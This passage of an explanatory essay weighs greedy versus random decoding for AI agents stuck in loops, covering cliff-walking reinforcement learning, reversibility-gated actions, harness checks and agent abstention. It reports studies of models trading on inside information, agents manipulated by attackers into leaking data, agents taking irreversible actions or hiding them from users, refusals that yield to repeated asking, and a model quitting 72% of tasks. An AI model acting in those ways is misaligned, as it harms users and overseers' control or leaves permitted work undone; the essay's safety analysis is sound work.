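Forbidding the harmful action removes the conflict. If the harness blocks it every time, the agent can run at T = 2 and leave the loop after about four steps, always through a useful action. With one harmful action, a filter that catches it nine times out of ten still lowers the risk at T = 2 to 1%, the same as at T = 1 without a filter. With 100 harmful actions, the filter would have to catch 99 out of 100 attempts to do as well.

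### What determinism makes possible

If a deterministic agent fails, engineers can rerun it from the same state, find the step that went wrong and check that their correction works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making language models deterministic by default, but grants that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

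Determinism also reduces the testing needed. In a deterministic environment, one run from a given starting state shows what a deterministic agent will always do from there. If the agent acts randomly and fails once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs from that state for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) use this property to map an agent's behavior before deployment. They start the policy from many states and draw two maps. The first shows how quickly neighboring starting points move apart. Sharp ridges on this map separate starting regions that lead the agent to different places, and a good policy should produce such a ridge along the edge of an obstacle. The second map shows where the runs end after a fixed number of steps. A peak away from the goal may be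 a trap, or just a part of the route that many runs pass through. To tell which, they start new runs from each peak and check whether the agent reaches the goal.

This check made a large difference in a maze with a U-shaped obstacle. The peaks outside the goal together had 1.23 times the density of the goal, but this ratio fell to 0.07 after Nasir and Zenati discounted the peaks from which the agent went on to the goal. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the ratio for a pretrained policy they had downloaded was 3.90 both before and after the discount. The agent therefore didn't reach the landing pad from any of the peaks, and the map showed many runs drifting into looping patterns.

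The LunarLander map covers only a small part of the lander's possible starting states. Each state consists of eight numbers, and the map varies only the two for position, with speed and angle held at zero. Trying 100 values for each of the eight would require 10^16 starting points.

Nasir and Zenati also derive a guarantee that small disturbances stay small. For a policy that balances a pendulum, the guarantee ensures that two runs will be within 0.05 of each other after 20 steps only if they start within 0.00000003 of each other, a difference too small for most sensors to measure. The policy itself is probably much more stable than this, because the calculation assumes that a disturbance always grows at the fastest rate found anywhere in the region. For a language-model agent, whose state is a long text, it isn't clear along which dimensions a disturbance should be measured.

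### Similar inputs, different outcomes

A small change in input can completely change how a deterministic agent behaves. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested language models in a published scenario that tempts an agent to trade on inside information. They changed details that should not matter, such as company names, tool names and wording. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. They ran each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7, so chance explains little of this spread.

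A test of one wording can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to how an agent will respond to another wording. Rabanser and colleagues also found that many agents were sensitive to paraphrased instructions. They ran each task five times with 15 models, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across all models, partly because temperature 0 is not fully deterministic on shared hardware.

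Greedy tests can also miss what a model would do at another temperature. In the three-action example, a thousand greedy tests would all produce the harmless action. If a developer then raises the temperature to break the loop, the agent starts taking actions that never appeared in the tests. Joshi and colleagues argue for this reason that greedy tests underestimate rare dangerous outputs. Their argument is strong for models that sample when deployed, but weaker for a model that runs greedily in deployment on the tested inputs, because its users then get the path the developer tested.

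### Rare actions at scale

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the chance of a harmful action is about 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 1,000 steps, and harm is practically certain over 100,000. Keeping the chance below 1% over 10,000 steps requires a rate of about one in a million per step. The three-action agent's rate is 1 in 1,000 at T = 1 and about 1.2 in a million at T = 0.5. If many copies of it faced that choice 10,000 times in total, the chance of harm would be close to 100% at T = 1 and about 1.2% at T = 0.5.

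Small tests usually miss such rates. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is safe in a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method estimates how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behavior, then forecasts what will happen in deployment from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test.

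Making the agents deterministic doesn't necessarily lower the average number of failures. If a deterministic agent makes a harmful choice in one situation out of 10,000, and its users bring it many different situations, it does harm about as often as the random agent. But if a thousand deterministic copies face the same situation, either all of them do harm or none do, whereas random copies fail independently of one another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the consistent part of an AI system's error bias, which it compares to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and the inconsistent part variance, which it compares to industrial accidents. Greedy decoding can remove most of the variance that comes from sampling, but it leaves the bias.

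### Measurements across temperatures and seeds

Measurements of whether higher temperatures make models more dangerous are mixed. Libert and colleagues varied the temperature in the insider-trading scenario, again with 300 runs per setting. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent the same safety-related prompts to models many times and counted every unsafe or incoherent response as a failure. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters made the same decisions on 876 harmful requests when only the random seed changed. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices.

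| Measure | Model | T = 0 | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the rules (Libert and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | 53.3% at 0.6 |
| | Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | about 30% from 0.7 |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | about 0% | about 0% at 1 |
| Failed responses (Broadwater) | Gemma 3N E4B | 5.5% | 7.6% at 1 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | about 8% | about 3% at 0.8 |
| Requests with changing decisions (Larsen) | average of four | 7.8% | 19.4% at 1 |

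A higher temperature should make unlikely violations more likely and likely ones less likely, and the insider-trading results roughly fit this pattern. Mistral Small 3.2, which broke the rules in 59 to 76% of runs, did so slightly less often as the temperature rose. Like Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always refused. That may reflect a robust disposition, or training on this well-known scenario. The temperature setting may also have had no effect on GPT-5, because providers of reasoning models don't let users change it, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

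In Larsen's experiment, decisions became less consistent at higher temperatures, but the models didn't become more compliant on average. They fully complied least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. Part of the inconsistency came from the language model that judged the responses, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Many changes were between refusing and giving a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the share of requests with any change across all temperatures and seeds falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

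GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case of a model failing less often at higher temperatures. At temperature 0, 6.1% of its responses were gibberish and only about 1.3% were harmful. Broadwater doesn't say whether the gibberish was repetitive, but Duan and colleagues found that this model looped much more at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.6, so loops under greedy decoding may explain some of it. The failure rates of Broadwater's other three models changed little between 0 and 0.8 in the main comparison.

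Groups of agents may be less sensitive to temperature. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the influence of a majority on a model's opinion was nearly the same at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in both models tested.

Inconsistent refusals also create a practical weakness, because someone who is refused can ask again. Larsen examined the roughly 13% of model and request combinations in which the model complied at least once in 20 attempts. For half of these, the expected number of attempts needed to get compliance was two or fewer. Repeating a request with identical wording would not work on a deterministic model, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, any attack that succeeds on such a model works every time.

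### Noise beside a cliff

A standard example in reinforcement learning shows why it can be dangerous to add noise to an agent that learned to act without it. The agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives a reward of -100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs beside the cliff.

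Suppose this route has ten steps beside the cliff, and the agent uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and four directions. At each of those steps it has a 2.5% chance of walking off, so it falls on about

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

of crossings. One row further up, it falls only if it takes two random steps down in a row. That happens on about 0.6% of crossings, and the safer route is only two steps longer.

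Q-learning learns the route beside the cliff, even if the agent keeps falling off during training. A similar method, Sarsa, learns a safer one. The two methods differ only in the value toward which they move their estimate after each step:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new state. Q-learning assumes the agent will act perfectly from then on, so its estimates leave out future random steps. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Sarsa estimates the value of the noisy policy the agent actually follows, so cells beside the cliff get lower values.

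Neither route is always better. Without noise, the agent never falls from the shorter route, so the detour wastes two steps. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that developers often train Q-learning agents with noise and then evaluate them with ε = 0, which suits what Q-learning has learned. Adding noise to a finished Q-learning agent to free it from loops is dangerous because the noise also affects its moves beside every cliff on its route. Training with the same noise helps only if the rewards include the harm, since Sarsa would also walk along the edge if falling carried no penalty.

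### Randomizing only what can be undone

One way to make random actions safer is to randomize only among those that the agent or its harness can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tools of language-model agents into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for tools with consequences such as sending information to outsiders. In R1, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. To do this, it must have a complete record of that state and permission to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows small lasting differences. By default, their software asks a person before any action in R2 to R4.

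About 68% of the 536 classified tools are in R0 or R1, so the rule would leave many agents plenty to choose from. But these labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six moved to a more reversible one. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

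Reversibility can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a private file and requesting a web page are harmless alone, but a request made after reading the file can send its contents to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated agents, and could identify the action that served the attack in 29 of them. Requiring confirmation before every action that changes something would have stopped 18 of those actions. All 29 would have been stopped if web requests had also required confirmation, as possible leaks, once the agent had read data.

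Telling a model that its actions are reversible may make it less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on requests that could match more than one item. Some agents went ahead much more often when the action could be undone, with increases of 21 to 44 percentage points for four agents in one condition. In another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the action at most half the time. Users are unlikely to undo an action they don't know about, so the harness itself should report it.

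#### Recording the random choices

Engineers can exactly repeat a run that involves random behavior if the harness records the seed and the model, software and environment behave identically. Recording the chosen actions as well is safer, because they show what happened even if a later run differs. Developers can't predict failures from either record. For that, they need many test runs, with outcome frequencies that stay stable from one test to the next. Joshi and colleagues call this stability distributional reproducibility and consider it more useful than identical text.

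#### A rule for the three-action agent

These measures fit together in a simple procedure:

1. The agent runs at a low temperature until a detector reports a loop.
2. The harness raises the temperature, but carries out only actions that it can undo.
3. It records each random choice.
4. If the agent is still stuck after ten attempts, the harness stops it and asks a person.

Suppose the harness correctly classifies the useful exit as reversible and the harmful action as irreversible. At T = 2, the agent then has a 25% chance of escaping on each attempt, so it escapes within ten attempts in about 94% of runs and hands the other 6% to a person. An agent that runs at T = 0.5 without these rules and stops after 20 steps would hand 78% of its runs to a person.

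None of the studies above tests the whole procedure. It also can't resolve a loop on its own when the only useful exit is an irreversible action, such as sending an email that the task requires. Step 2 blocks that action, so every such loop goes to a person.

### Stopping or asking a person

An agent can also stop by itself. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and possible harm. Just mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B quit none.

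The loss of helpfulness was probably small because of the choice of tasks. The tasks were designed to go wrong, and most models were not very helpful in them to begin with. In ordinary work, an agent that quit 72% of the time would be nearly useless.

Agents also often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Some agents detected the problem only after acting. One agent, asked to rebook a flight, canceled the old one and then found that there was no suitable replacement. A check in the harness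 before each irreversible action would catch such cases without relying on the model to detect them.

Those checks take up people's time. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the rule that treats web requests as possible leaks would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Requiring approval only when an agent is stuck or about to do something it can't undo reduces the number of requests.

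### When being stuck is the safer failure

Being stuck is usually safer than acting randomly if the repeated action is harmless, a delay does little harm, and the alternatives include something irreversible. One example is an agent that has access to a company's payment system but keeps opening the same page. A step limit caps the waste, and a person can then take over without having to repair anything. Without a limit, the same loop can use up a computing budget or lock others out of a file they need.

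If the repeated action does harm, the harness should stop the agent immediately. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card again each time it fails to receive a confirmation. If randomness gives it a 10% chance of escaping the loop on each pass, it will still make ten charges on average. That is much better than looping endlessly, but far worse than stopping after the second charge.

Sometimes stopping is dangerous too. A real spacecraft circling above its landing pad is using up fuel, and it can't switch off its engines or wait for a person to answer. Libert and colleagues include a similar case, in which an agent monitoring a chemical plant has to decide whether to act on a leak before its manager replies. Using random actions to break the spacecraft's loop would be reckless. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear plants often use safe modes, which a system switches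 to when it becomes too uncertain. For the spacecraft, this could be a simple landing program that engineers have tested separately and that takes over while there is still enough fuel to land.
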